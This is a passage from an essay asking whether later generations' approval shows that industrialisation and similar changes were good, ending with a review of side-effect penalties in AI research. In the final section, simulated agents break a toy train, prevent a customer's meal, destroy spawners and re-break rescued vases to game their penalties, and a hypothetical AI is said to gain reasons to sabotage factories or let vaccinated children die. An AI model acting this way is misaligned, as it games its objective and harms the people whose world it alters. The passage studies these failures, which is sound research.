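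If morality had been falling for 70 years, people's reports of how others were currently behaving should have become steadily worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 questions about current behaviour, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. More than four million people answered them between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers, so there was almost no trend.

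Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases together create the illusion. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the remembered past look better. If so, the illusion should weaken for years before a person was born. To test this, they asked 387 Americans to rate how kind, honest and good people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the respondent's birth, 5.13 for the year of birth, 4.96 for the year the respondent turned 20 and 4.27 for 2021. On average, respondents thought the decline had begun around the time they were born.

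This bias probably makes polls understate how much people value the changes of the past fifty years. It may also affect comparisons with 1750, which nobody remembers, because respondents rated 2021 below even the years before their birth. But the study was about kindness and honesty, so it does not show that people are wrong when they say housing used to cost less or there used to be more birds.

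People also seem able to recognize particular gains even when they sense a general decline. In the surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved. In an older survey of 44 nations, Pew Research Center found that people strongly believed their traditional way of life was disappearing, but most also said food and medicine had become easier to get.

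### Has anyone asked about industrialisation itself?

No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample whether industrialisation was good on balance. The nearest thing is the economist Vincent Geloso's informal survey of university students, described by HumanProgress, a website that promotes a favourable view of economic progress. The students believed that only the rich had gained and that the poor had suffered from dirty cities and bad health. This is slight evidence from an interested source, but it fits what historians say about popular opinion. Maw notes in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* that popular and academic accounts often treat it as self-evident that rapid industrialisation was bad for workers, although many economic historians disagree. One of them, Mokyr (2021), calls industrialisation the beginning of "a world of plenty".

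A student who thinks the Industrial Revolution was bad for workers may still be glad to live in an industrial society, so a poll would need a separate question for each opinion.

The 1999 survey asked 1,546 adults about particular changes of the twentieth century, and about half of them judged each item. The remaining respondents said the change had made little difference or gave no opinion.

| Change | For the better | For the worse |
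|---|---|---|
| Radio | 96% | 1% |
| The automobile | 91% | 6% |
| The computer | 87% | 8% |
| Birth control pills | 72% | 10% |
| Growth of the suburbs | 52% | 21% |
| Nuclear energy | 48% | 30% |
| Wide use of credit cards | 22% | 68% |
| Nuclear weapons | 19% | 63% |

These figures are the best support for the claim that later generations approve, because each question concerns one change. They also show that approval depends heavily on the change. People liked machines they could buy and use, but were less sure about changes to where and how people live. Experience also affected approval. Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* reports that 63% of people living in suburbs approved of the growth of suburbs, compared with 42% of people in rural areas. In the same 1999 survey, 65% said life had got worse for farmers since about 1950.

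The pattern was similar in 2026. According to YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects*, 62% of Americans said technology had been good for their own lives and 49% said it had been good for society. While 76% called computers' effect on society positive, only 26% said the same of social media. A question about "technology" in general would average over these answers, and so does the claim that people approve of past transformations.

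### Whose approval is missing?

Polls miss the generations who lived through the transition. Pollsters also usually ask people to judge only their own country, which matters for industrialisation because many of the people it harmed lived outside the countries that gained from it first.

In 1860, Americans held nearly four million people in slavery, and British mills got roughly three quarters of their cotton from the American South. Historians disagree about how much slavery contributed to Britain's industrial growth and whether the mills could have grown as quickly without it. But the mills did use cotton that enslaved people had picked, and nobody asked those people whether cheap cloth in Britain justified their enslavement.

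Their descendants often prefer the present more strongly than other people do. In the 2025 survey, only 11% of Black Americans chose a time 50 or more years ago, compared with 24% of White Americans. In South Africa in 2017, 52% of Black people said life had improved over 50 years, compared with 27% of White people. This preference partly reflects changes other than technology. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), 47% of White Americans but only 26% of Black Americans named technology as the biggest improvement of the previous half-century, and 21% of Black Americans named civil rights. People may be glad that segregation ended without approving of the economy that slavery helped to build, and they cannot consent on behalf of their ancestors.

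The evidence about colonised people is just as indirect. YouGov's *Britain’s young are becoming increasingly critical of the empire* reports that 33% of Britons thought the British Empire was more something to be proud of than ashamed of, 21% thought the reverse, and 39% thought it was neither. An earlier poll, described in History News Network's *The British Empire is 'something to be proud of'*, found 59% proud and 19% ashamed, but apparently offered no "neither" option. Both polls surveyed Britons. In 2017, 69% of Indians said life was better than 50 years before, but that comparison starts in 1967, two decades after independence, so it doesn't show whether weavers in Bengal should have lost their trade to Lancashire.

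Farmed animals cannot answer polls. The world now slaughters more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and industrial methods made that scale possible. Breeders have produced meat chickens that grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s, often faster than their legs can support. The animals' behavior gives some evidence of what they want. In an experiment published in 2000, lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, and the lamest birds ate the most. If animal suffering counts for much, even unanimous human approval would leave out most of those affected.

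People not yet born may also judge industrialisation differently. Coal and oil powered most of it, and some of the carbon dioxide they released will stay in the air for thousands of years. People in 2200 might blame us for flooded coasts, or they might be rich enough to adapt and thank us. Today's polls can't settle this, because the people answering them have enjoyed most of the energy but suffered only some of the warming.

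### What do opponents of industrial society want?

Some writers reject the favourable verdict outright, but they often object to different things. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Responses to Industrialization* quotes Engels's charge that the English middle classes were guilty of "mass murder". Engels objected to how owners ran the machines, but he accepted the machines themselves and wanted workers to take over the factories rather than abolish them.

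Mohandas Gandhi went further in *Hind Swaraj* (1909), blaming machinery for impoverishing India, where hand spinners and weavers had lost their customers to British mills. He later softened this position, saying he objected to the craze for labour-saving machines while thousands had no work. He made an exception for the sewing machine, which he thought spared people drudgery without putting them out of work. Gandhi was judging industrialisation from a country that had suffered from it before benefiting, so his view helps fill a gap in the polls.

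The best-known movement of this kind today is degrowth. Its supporters, such as the anthropologist Jason Hickel, argue that rich countries should deliberately produce less and use less energy, because economic growth is damaging the living world faster than technology can repair it. Most want to keep modern medicine and expand public services, while cutting production they think adds little to well-being, such as private jets and advertising. A degrowth supporter can therefore approve of antibiotics, clean water and smaller families, and still think industrial growth has gone too far.

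Hickel also disputes the usual history. In a 2023 paper, Dylan Sullivan and Hickel compared wages, heights and death rates across several regions since the sixteenth century. They argued that living conditions often worsened as regions joined the capitalist world economy and improved much later, when labour and anti-colonial movements gained power. The late improvement agrees with the British wage record, but it is harder to show that political movements caused it, because medicine and productivity were improving at the same time.

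Critics of degrowth argue that Britain and several other countries have cut their emissions while their economies grew. Supporters answer that the cuts are too slow. The two sides disagree mainly about how much more growth the planet can support, and someone on either side could still prefer living today to living in 1750.

A smaller group of anti-civilisation writers, including the American John Zerzan, reject farming as well as industry. They value the freedom and equality of small bands of hunter-gatherers. Their position is weakest on child mortality, since close to half of children in such societies died before adulthood. Hunting and gathering also could not feed eight billion people. But these writers do ask whether people lost something valuable and no longer notice its absence, a question most polls leave out.

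### Which changes did people come to regret?

Industrialisation, cities, modern medicine and smaller families appear in this argument because many people regard them as successes. Other changes also had confident supporters, but later generations condemned them.

- **Lobotomy.** Surgeons cut connections in the front of the brain to treat mental illness. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. American surgeons performed about 40,000 of these operations, which left many patients passive or disabled. Drugs largely replaced the operation from the 1950s.
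- **Thalidomide.** A West German company began selling this sedative in 1957 and advertised it as safe. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects before the company withdrew it in 1961. Doctors now use it, with strict controls, against a blood cancer and a complication of leprosy.
- **Leaded petrol.** American companies started to sell it in 1923 because lead made engines run more smoothly. Health scientists warned in 1925 that the exhaust would slowly poison people. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.
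- **Eugenics.** Many scientists and social reformers wanted to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000.
- **Forced collectivisation.** From 1929 the Soviet government drove peasants into collective farms and seized grain to feed cities and pay for machinery. The famine of 1932 and 1933 killed at least five million people.

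Other changes still divide people. The skeletons of many early farmers are shorter and show more disease than those of earlier hunter-gatherers, and in 1987 the scientist Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. But farming also made cities, writing and modern medicine possible. Americans are split on social media. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 38% said its invention had been good for humanity, while 64% said the same of the internet.

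Americans' opinion of nuclear weapons worsened within a lifetime. In 1947, 17% of Americans told Gallup that the atomic bomb was the greatest invention ever, second only to electricity. By 2005 it had dropped off the list, and in a 2014 YouGov poll Americans named nuclear weapons the worst invention. Some strategists still credit the bomb with preventing a third world war, and if they are right, the public has come to condemn something that saved millions of lives.

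### Can anyone calculate a success rate?

Suppose later generations approve of a share r of all great transformations. If someone picked four at random, the chance that later generations approved of all four would be r⁴, which is about 66% if r is 0.9 but only about 6% if r is 0.5. Four approvals out of four would therefore be good evidence that later generations usually approve. But if someone picks only from the transformations that people approve of, all four will be approved whatever r is, so the list is no evidence of how often later generations approve.

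Adding the five condemned cases reduces the apparent success rate from four out of four to four out of nine. Adding the three contested cases makes it between four and seven out of twelve, depending on how one counts them. These figures are no better as estimates, because the failures were hand-picked too. They only show how much the result depends on which cases the compiler chooses.

A defender of the argument could fairly object that lobotomy and thalidomide were mistakes within medicine, not transformations on the scale of industrialisation. Limiting the list to the largest changes would remove them, but farming, colonial conquest and collectivisation would probably remain. The objection also raises the problem of what to count as one change. If thalidomide counts as part of modern medicine, people can regret it and still approve of modern medicine as a whole. Collectivisation could likewise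 count as part of industrialisation, because it helped to pay for Soviet factories, and one of the four successes would then include a catastrophe.

The four standard cases are not independent either. The same countries usually went through all of them within a century or two, and each affected the others. Counting them separately therefore makes the record look larger than it is, and they may be closer to one success with four parts.

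Even with a complete list of past transformations, researchers would have to decide how much weight to give each one and at what date to judge it. It is not obvious how many vaccines would make up for one famine, and the answer depends on whether enslaved people and chickens count. The date matters because opinions change. A survey in 1949 might have counted lobotomy as a success, and opinion about falling birth rates is already shifting. Researchers cannot agree on a success rate while they disagree about these choices, and more polling would not settle those disagreements.

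The historical record also leaves out the worst possible result. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. If they had fought one that killed everybody, nobody would be alive to judge nuclear weapons a mistake. People can only look back on transformations that left survivors, so even a perfect count of past verdicts would be of little use in estimating the risk of a change that leaves none.

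## Does approval afterwards show that a change was good?

Industrialisation could have been a mistake even if every later generation approved of it, because people are often glad of decisions they should not have made. Someone who had a child far too young may love the child and not want to change the past, but still tell a younger sister to wait.

### Glad of the wrong choice

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman gives the example of choosing between seeing a film and working on a paper for the evening. She realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work.

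A principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires would justify this kind of reasoning. Under this principle, you should already prefer something if you reasonably expect that you will later prefer it, that the preference will be reasonable then, and that you will be no worse placed than now to know the facts or judge what matters. The argument from past transformations applies similar reasoning to whole societies: people today prefer the industrial world and know at least as much as people did in 1750, so people in 1750 should have preferred it too.

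Harman argues that the principle is false, and her simplest counterexample is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can predict that she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. She should still wait, because her life would go much better and she would be a better mother later.

In the other, more controversial counterexample, the parents of a deaf baby must decide whether to give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech. If they decline, he will probably grow into a happy adult, and deaf culture will have greatly shaped his character and friendships. His parents will love him and will not wish he had become someone very different. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because deafness rules out more good things than it makes possible. Many deaf people disagree, but her objection to the principle requires only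 the weaker claim that the parents are not obliged to prefer leaving him deaf.

In both cases the later preference is reasonable, and nobody has been misled. The parents came to love a particular person only after the decision, so that love could not have given them a reason for the same preference when they decided. Harman contrasts this with belief. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth stays the same, so it can make sense to treat a better-informed future self as an expert. Preferences, however, can reasonably change as attachments change.

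The girl will also be glad if she waits. She will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and will be thankful that her life led to him. Because she will be glad either way, predicting her gladness cannot help her choose.

How strongly people approve of a decision afterwards is a poor guide to how good it was. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet Mary would be gladder of a fifth child than of a sensible decision to stop at four, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does. If she chose the option she would be gladder of, she would make the worse decision.

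Harman still thinks the reasoning about the paper is sound. Finishing the paper is the better option, which explains both why the writer should finish it and why she will be glad she did. Harman treats later gladness as a reason that other facts can defeat. It loses its force if it is unreasonable, comes from misleading evidence or from love for someone, or if the person can no longer identify with who they would otherwise have become. People who look back on industrialisation usually love people it brought into their lives, and can hardly imagine themselves as villagers in a world without it.

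### Deciding for someone else

The girl in Harman's example is deciding at least partly about her own life, whereas mill owners and politicians were deciding for other people, many of them not yet born. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines this kind of case, where the justification becomes "you'll be glad I did it".

Howard retells a story about an old man from the Fratellini family of circus clowns. When he was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it and complained that people now disapprove of such things. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, since he might well have been grateful for the same treatment himself, but that gratitude does not justify breaking a child's legs.

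Howard argues that the father's mistake is to consider only the future in which he breaks the boy's legs. Later attitudes can help justify a decision made for someone else, but only if the person deciding considers the attitudes each relevant option would produce. A son with healthy legs would hardly have resented his father for leaving them alone. The old clown's gratitude therefore gives the father no reason to prefer the injury.

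To apply Howard's condition to industrialisation, we would need to know what people in an England without steam power would now think of their own history. They might be as glad to have avoided industrialisation as we are to have had it, in which case we could learn nothing from our approval about which history was better. Or they might be losing a quarter of their children and wishing for better medicine. We can't tell which, because the surveys cover only our history. The problem would be worse for an AI that aimed at later approval, since it might be able to shape the people who would judge it.

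### The approvers exist because of the change

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, that if a person's parents had conceived a month earlier or later, that person would never have existed. The child would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been someone else. Small events can therefore change who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit noted that a British miners' strike in 1974 made television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.

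Railways and factories changed whom people met and married and when they conceived children, which changed which people were born. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. After a century or two, probably none of us could. Everyone who now approves of industrialisation owes their existence to it, and we cannot ask the people who would have lived otherwise whether they approve.

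Parfit's best-known example shows how badly this can distort later approval. A community chooses to use up certain resources, a policy he calls Depletion. Compared with conserving the resources, this makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The people in those worse centuries still have lives worth living, and they would never have been born if the community had chosen conservation. Parfit thinks that if they knew this, they would not regret the choice. A policy can therefore lower the quality of life for centuries and still win the approval of those who live with the result.

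A real case illustrates the same point on a smaller scale. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. He wrote that his early years had been hard but his life was now well worth living, and that it was outrageous to suggest he should not have been born. Parfit sided with the politician. He thought it would have been better if the mother had waited and given some other child a better start, and that her son could accept this without regretting his own life.

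Parfit's reasoning also rules out a common argument *for* industrialisation. Nobody alive today can claim that it made them better off than they would otherwise have been, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit proposes comparing the quality of lives regardless of who lives them. If the same number of people would exist either way, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. Using this principle, we can compare how well people live now with how well other people would have lived without industry, without relying on anyone's approval.

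However, the principle covers only cases where the number of people stays the same, and industrialisation probably changed how many people lived as well as which people lived. Parfit said that choices that change how many people exist require a further principle, which he called Theory X and had not found.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace took the connection between love and the past further in his 2013 book *The View from Here*, summarised in *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016). According to Wallace, to love someone unconditionally is to be committed to affirming whatever was necessary for that person to exist, which means preferring on balance that it happened. A mother who loves the child she had at fourteen cannot wholeheartedly wish that she had waited. But Wallace denies that this makes her decision right after the fact. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in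 the London Review of Books, illustrates the distinction with a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport. You miss your plane, and it crashes. You can't wish that your friend had kept the promise, but your friend still ought to have kept it.

Wallace concludes from this reasoning that our attachments may commit us to affirming terrible events that happened long before we were born. Suppose a woman's great-great-grandparents met in a Lancashire cotton mill. Enslaved people in America picked much of the mill's cotton, and without that cotton the couple might never have met. On Wallace's view, her children's love for her commits them to affirming a history that includes slavery. Wallace accepts this and calls the result a modest form of nihilism.

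Nagel finds this extravagant and proposes a "statute of limitations" on how far back affirmation reaches, so that we can take the distant past as given and reserve gladness and regret for what came afterwards. It isn't clear where the limit should fall, but the disagreement makes little difference here. If Wallace is right, being glad of our lives commits us to affirming slavery as well as steam engines, so our gladness cannot be evidence that either was good. We can be glad of our lives without taking any view of the Industrial Revolution if Nagel is right.

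### When the standard itself changes

People can also come to approve of a change because their preferences have adapted to it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), the social theorist Jon Elster took as his model of adaptive preferences the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a good society if those wants adjust to whatever is possible. By that measure the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, but according to the preface to the reissue, he would have done better if we had given them to him.

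Elster used the Industrial Revolution as an example. The economists Martin Binder and Ulrich Witt set it out formally in *As Innovations Drive Economic Growth, Do They also Raise Well-Being?* Call the state before industrialisation x and the state after it y. Let u₀ measure well-being by the preferences people had before, and u₁ by the preferences they had afterwards. Elster's case has three parts:

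u₀(x) > u₀(y)

u₁(y) > u₁(x)

u₀(x) > u₁(y)

The first two lines mean that each generation prefers its own world. The third means that the earlier generation was better off in its world than the later one is in the new world. People were happier before what Elster calls the "fancy new things" arrived, but would be miserable if they had to give them up now.

This could happen, for example, if industry creates new wants faster than it satisfies them. Suppose people before industrialisation have ten wants, six of which are satisfied. The industrial world would satisfy only five of those ten, perhaps because it provides better clothes but takes away quiet and control over one's own hours. It would also give people ten new wants and satisfy six of them.

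| | Old state (x) | New state (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the ten old wants | 6 met (60%) | 5 met (50%) |
| Judged by all twenty wants | 6 met (30%) | 11 met (55%) |

All three inequalities hold if satisfaction is measured by the percentage of wants met. The later generation would overwhelmingly reject a return to the old state, because its satisfaction would fall from 55% to 30%. A pollster would find strong approval of industrialisation, even though satisfaction had fallen from 60% to 55%.

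However, the third inequality depends on measuring well-being as the percentage of wants met. If well-being is the *number* of wants met, the old generation scores 6 and the new one 11, so the new one is better off. People's choices can't settle which scale is right, because a choice only shows how someone ranks x and y by their preferences at the time. Doubling every number in the bottom row would reverse the third inequality without changing anyone's choices. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker makes this objection in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), arguing that utilities under different preferences are not comparable.

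Someone who thinks that well-being is a feeling could reasonably reply that feelings have a real intensity, whether or not choices reveal it. But nobody measured how people felt in 1750. Elster's case shows that a change can reduce well-being and still win strong approval later, but it doesn't show that this happened.

### Can "progress" survive changing preferences?

Von Weizsäcker thinks we can call one generation's world better than another's by looking at how people got from one to the other, even if each generation prefers its own world and nobody can compare their levels of satisfaction. He calls a sequence of changes an improvement path if people judge each change an improvement by the preferences they hold when it occurs.

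Such a path would be a poor definition of progress if someone could feel that life was improving at every step and still end up where they began. Von Weizsäcker argues that adaptive preferences prevent this, because people who adapt come to value what they have more and what they left behind less. Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will prefer Paris even more after moving there. By contrast, people who always want what they don't have could end up back where they started.

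The 2005 theorem concerns a single consumer whose tastes depend on what that person has consumed in the past. It assumes that:

- at any given prices and income, the consumer has one best choice
- more of every good is always better
- very small changes in the goods or in tastes do not reverse a definite preference
- on a fixed budget, the consumer's habits eventually settle into the same pattern, whatever their tastes were at the start
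- no improvement path returns to where it began

Von Weizsäcker then proves that some function V ranks every combination of goods. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement path leads from x to y, starting with tastes adapted to x. This gives "progress" a consistent meaning even though the consumer's tastes change.

The argument relies heavily on the last assumption, which von Weizsäcker simply used as the definition of adaptive preferences in 2005. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he started from the more natural definition in the Berlin example and proved that, under some further technical conditions, improvement paths never circle back. The conditions matter, because he also gives an example in which preferences are adaptive and the path still circles back. Suppose people can live on a farm, in a town or in a suburb. People used to the farm rank the town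 first, then the farm, then the suburb. Once used to the town, they rank the suburb first, then the town, then the farm. Once used to the suburb, they rank the farm first, then the suburb, then the town. Each move is an improvement when they make it, and they never wish to return to the place they have just left, yet after three moves they are back on the farm.

The proof rules out such circles when people can vary the amounts of many goods little by little. People can do this with bread and cloth, but choosing a way of life may be more like choosing between a few distinct options, such as farm, town and suburb. The proof also assumes that more is always better, which is doubtful at the scale of a civilisation. Mill, for one, did not share that assumption.

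Von Weizsäcker offers a shortcut to show why circles are unlikely. Assume that satisfaction can be compared across different tastes after all, and that getting used to something never makes a person less satisfied with it. Write U(x₁; q₀) for the satisfaction that x₁ gives to someone whose tastes are adapted to x₀. Along an improvement path,

U(x₀; q₀) < U(x₁; q₀) ≤ U(x₁; q₁) < U(x₂; q₁) ≤ …

Each "<" is a step that people judge an improvement, and each "≤" is the adaptation that follows. Satisfaction rises with each step and doesn't fall during adaptation, so the path can't return to its start.

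The shortcut also implies that if people went from x to y along an improvement path, they must be more satisfied in y than they were in x, which contradicts Elster's third inequality. In the table, satisfaction fell from 60% to 55%, so no improvement path leads from the old state to the new one. Under these assumptions, if Elster's account is right, people did not accept some of the steps that led to industrial society.

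Von Weizsäcker extends the theorem to many people by requiring that each person's position improves along the way. In Britain, the handloom weavers' pay collapsed after 1805, so they were not on an improvement path. Even where everyone gains, he admits that people must not mind a neighbour gaining much more, which he calls a "no envy assumption". The theorem also assumes that the same consumer lives through the whole path, but nobody has lived from 1750 to today.

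### Does accepting every step mean accepting the whole?

Even if everyone had accepted every step of history, the first generation might still have rejected where it led. The economist Christoph Vanberg makes this point in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on von Weizsäcker's theory. A person may prefer x to z, but willingly move from x to y and later, with changed tastes, from y to z. Von Weizsäcker's ranking then puts z above x, although the person would have refused at the start to move directly from x to z.

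Family size shows how this could happen. A couple in 1870 who grew up among families with six children might have welcomed having four, and their grandchildren, used to smaller families, might have chosen two. Each generation would approve of its own change, but the couple of 1870 might have been dismayed that their grandchildren had only two children.

Von Weizsäcker connects the steps to the whole with his Improvement Axiom. He assumes that people offered a choice between an improvement path and staying where they are will choose the path, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. Vanberg finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for tobacco or alcohol. A smoker may want each cigarette at the time, but a non-smoker who can see where the habit leads refuses the first one. So the first generation's choice would depend on whether the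 path looks to them like learning the piano or like becoming addicted, and they might disagree about that.

Vanberg also worries about coercion. If z is "truly" better than x, an official might feel entitled to force people into z at once, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. Vanberg suggests that someone who cares about liberty doesn't need such a ranking, because people should be free to choose. But that answer suits learning the piano better than it suits industrialisation, since no individual could choose whether the country industrialised.

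In the 2013 paper, von Weizsäcker praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand and are glad of afterwards. This is close to Hanson's view of past changes. But the theorem doesn't imply that such products are progress, because launching them was not a step that the majority judged an improvement beforehand. Under the theorem, the result would be progress only if some other series of acceptable steps could have led there.

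The paper also offers the success of Western society over several centuries as "proof" (the paper's quotation marks) that preferences are adaptive. This reasoning may be circular. If people call the West a success because their preferences have adapted to it, we can't use that success to show that adaptation leads to real progress.

### When later approval counts as evidence

These arguments do not make later approval worthless. It is good evidence when it rests on better information about goods that both generations recognise. It is weak evidence when it rests on attachment to what the change produced, or on preferences that adapted to it. The difference lies in how likely people would be to approve of a bad change:

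odds that the change was good = earlier odds × P(approval if good) / P(approval if bad)

Even near-unanimous approval is weak evidence that a change was good if people would probably have approved of a bad one too. To use invented numbers, suppose a change is equally likely to be good or bad, and people approve of 90% of good changes. If attachment leads them to approve of 85% of bad changes as well, their approval raises the probability that the change was good only from 50% to 51%. If they approve of just 20% of bad changes, the probability rises to 82%.

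We can ask whether people before the change would have named the same benefit, whether those who approve have experienced both conditions, and whether they would still approve if they learned why they do. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences undermine people's autonomy because they form through influences that people are necessarily unaware of. The fox in the fable can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises that he thinks so only because he couldn't reach them, whereas a patient who is glad of an anaesthetic will still be glad after learning why.

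Child survival passes this test easily. Parents in 1750 already wanted their children to live, and some risked inoculation to protect a child from smallpox. They had every reason to adapt to child deaths but did not come to approve of them. People today also know that almost every child can survive and what that takes, which those parents did not. Many of us are descended from children whom medicine saved, so attachment plays some part in our approval, but the approval would make sense without it. Being glad that children now survive is no reason to approve of everything else that happened in the same period, such as the growth of the early mill towns.

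The evidence on city life is mixed. British cities are now healthier than the countryside, and a villager of 1750 would have recognised that as a gain. But people who grew up in a city tend to value a wide choice of jobs and company, while people who grew up in a village may care more about quiet and knowing their neighbours. Each group may be right about its own life, in which case Elster's first two inequalities both hold but don't settle which life is better. The most useful judgments come from people who moved as adults and could have gone back, because they have lived in both places. Today's city dwellers did not go through the transition, so their approval is hardly evidence that the gains justified the conditions in central Liverpool in 1840.

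Small families are the hardest case because people approve of them on several different grounds. A mother of eight in 1870 knew what repeated pregnancies did to her body and would have understood why her granddaughters wanted fewer children, so later approval rests partly on a good that both generations recognised. It also rests on a changed view of whether couples may limit their families. Most people now reject Malthus's moral objection to contraception, but their number doesn't show that he was wrong, because they are judging by the standard that changed. Refuting him requires a direct argument about the morality of contraception.

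Attachment also makes parents' contentment weak evidence that their family size was a good one. Parents are usually glad of all their children, whether they have two or six. Nobody misses an unconceived child the way they would miss one they know, so parents would probably be content with almost any family size.

Regret about family size, which the UNFPA survey suggests is common, is stronger evidence than approval because people feel it despite their attachments. But even regret is not conclusive. Harman leaves open whether some experiences could make it reasonable to regret a right choice, as love can make it reasonable to be glad of a wrong one.

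## What would AI designs that penalise unfamiliar outcomes have done in these cases?

Almost every child in England now survives, and a design that would have prevented this has a serious drawback, even if later approval proves little. The argument from past transformations assumes that a distance penalty would have prevented it, but only some penalties would have. One formula would have given a powerful AI built in 1750 a reason to sabotage the first steam-powered factories, while another would have let it ignore them.

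Researchers developed most of these formulas between 2015 and 2020 and tested them in small simulated worlds. They wanted to prevent side effects, the unwanted changes an AI makes while pursuing a goal.

### Distance from the starting state

The simplest penalty compares the world with how it was when the AI started. Shah and colleagues tested their own method against a penalty of this kind:

score(s) = reward(s) − λ × ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖

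Here s is the present state and s₀ is the starting state. The function f turns a state into a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and the vertical bars stand for the distance between two lists. The weight λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of distance from the start. The designer has to choose the features, and the AI gets no penalty for changing anything left off the list.

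In one test, a toy train ran along a track and the features included its position. An agent with this penalty broke the train immediately, because that kept its position the same.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) describes similar behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's only task was to reach a goal square, and leaving the dish alone did not slow it down. With two of the three penalties tested, agents that measured change from the starting state took the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi would have made the starting state impossible to restore, so these agents scored better by preventing the meal.

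The largest of these early tests was a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents to build or remove certain patterns, and penalised them by λ for every cell that differed from its starting value. On boards where nothing else moved, a moderate penalty reduced the damage to other patterns, though the agents were still far from safe. With larger penalties, they did almost nothing and never finished their tasks.

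Some boards contained "spawners", cells that keep producing new life at random. On these boards, the penalty made agents more destructive. They removed naturally occurring patterns, and would destroy a spawner on an otherwise empty part of the board rather than let it produce anything. Wainwright and Eckersley had deliberately chosen a crude penalty and did not expect it to work well in changing environments, so the result is evidence against this baseline but not against every distance penalty.

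By 1750, England's towns had been growing for 150 years and inventors were already improving steam pumps. An AI penalised for changes from that year's conditions would have lost points as people built mills and moved to Manchester, even if it had nothing to do with either. If it was powerful enough and its penalty weight λ was high enough, it would have had a reason to stop them.

### Comparing the world with what would have happened anyway

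An *inaction baseline* avoids this problem by comparing the world with the state it would have reached if the agent had done nothing. In the sushi restaurant, the customer would eat the dish if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. With this baseline, the agent left the dish alone under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried.

The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another test, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward. The vase breaks in the comparison world, where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under several penalties, agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

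An AI rewarded for vaccinating children in 1750 would have a similar incentive. In the comparison world, smallpox kills some of those children, so each survivor counts as a deviation for as long as they live. Once the AI had collected its reward, it could improve its score by letting them die of something else.

A *stepwise inaction baseline* removes this incentive. At each step, the agent compares the result of its latest action with the result of doing nothing at that step, starting from the current state of the world. It is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, because the next baseline includes the safe vase.

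Some effects take time to appear, so the agent also has to simulate what would follow from each choice. If it puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later and breaks only when it falls off the end. Simulating a conveyor belt is manageable, but an AI weighing up a steam engine in the 1770s would have had to foresee mill towns and a warmer climate.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard of safety. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an AI driver judged against that outcome would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley add that the AI might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice.

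*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure how much an AI has changed the world, not to judge how well the AI has done. So none of these baselines implies that the old world was good.

### Lost options and changed abilities

Designers also have to decide which changes to count. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which counts only lost options. They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best route takes and γ is a number such as 0.99. A state ten steps away then has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that nobody can ever reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss across all states:

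d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Because of the "max", a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a longer route leaves it movable. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, was the same for both routes because neither allowed an exact return. The relative reachability penalty depended on how many other states the stuck box ruled out, so the agent took the longer route.

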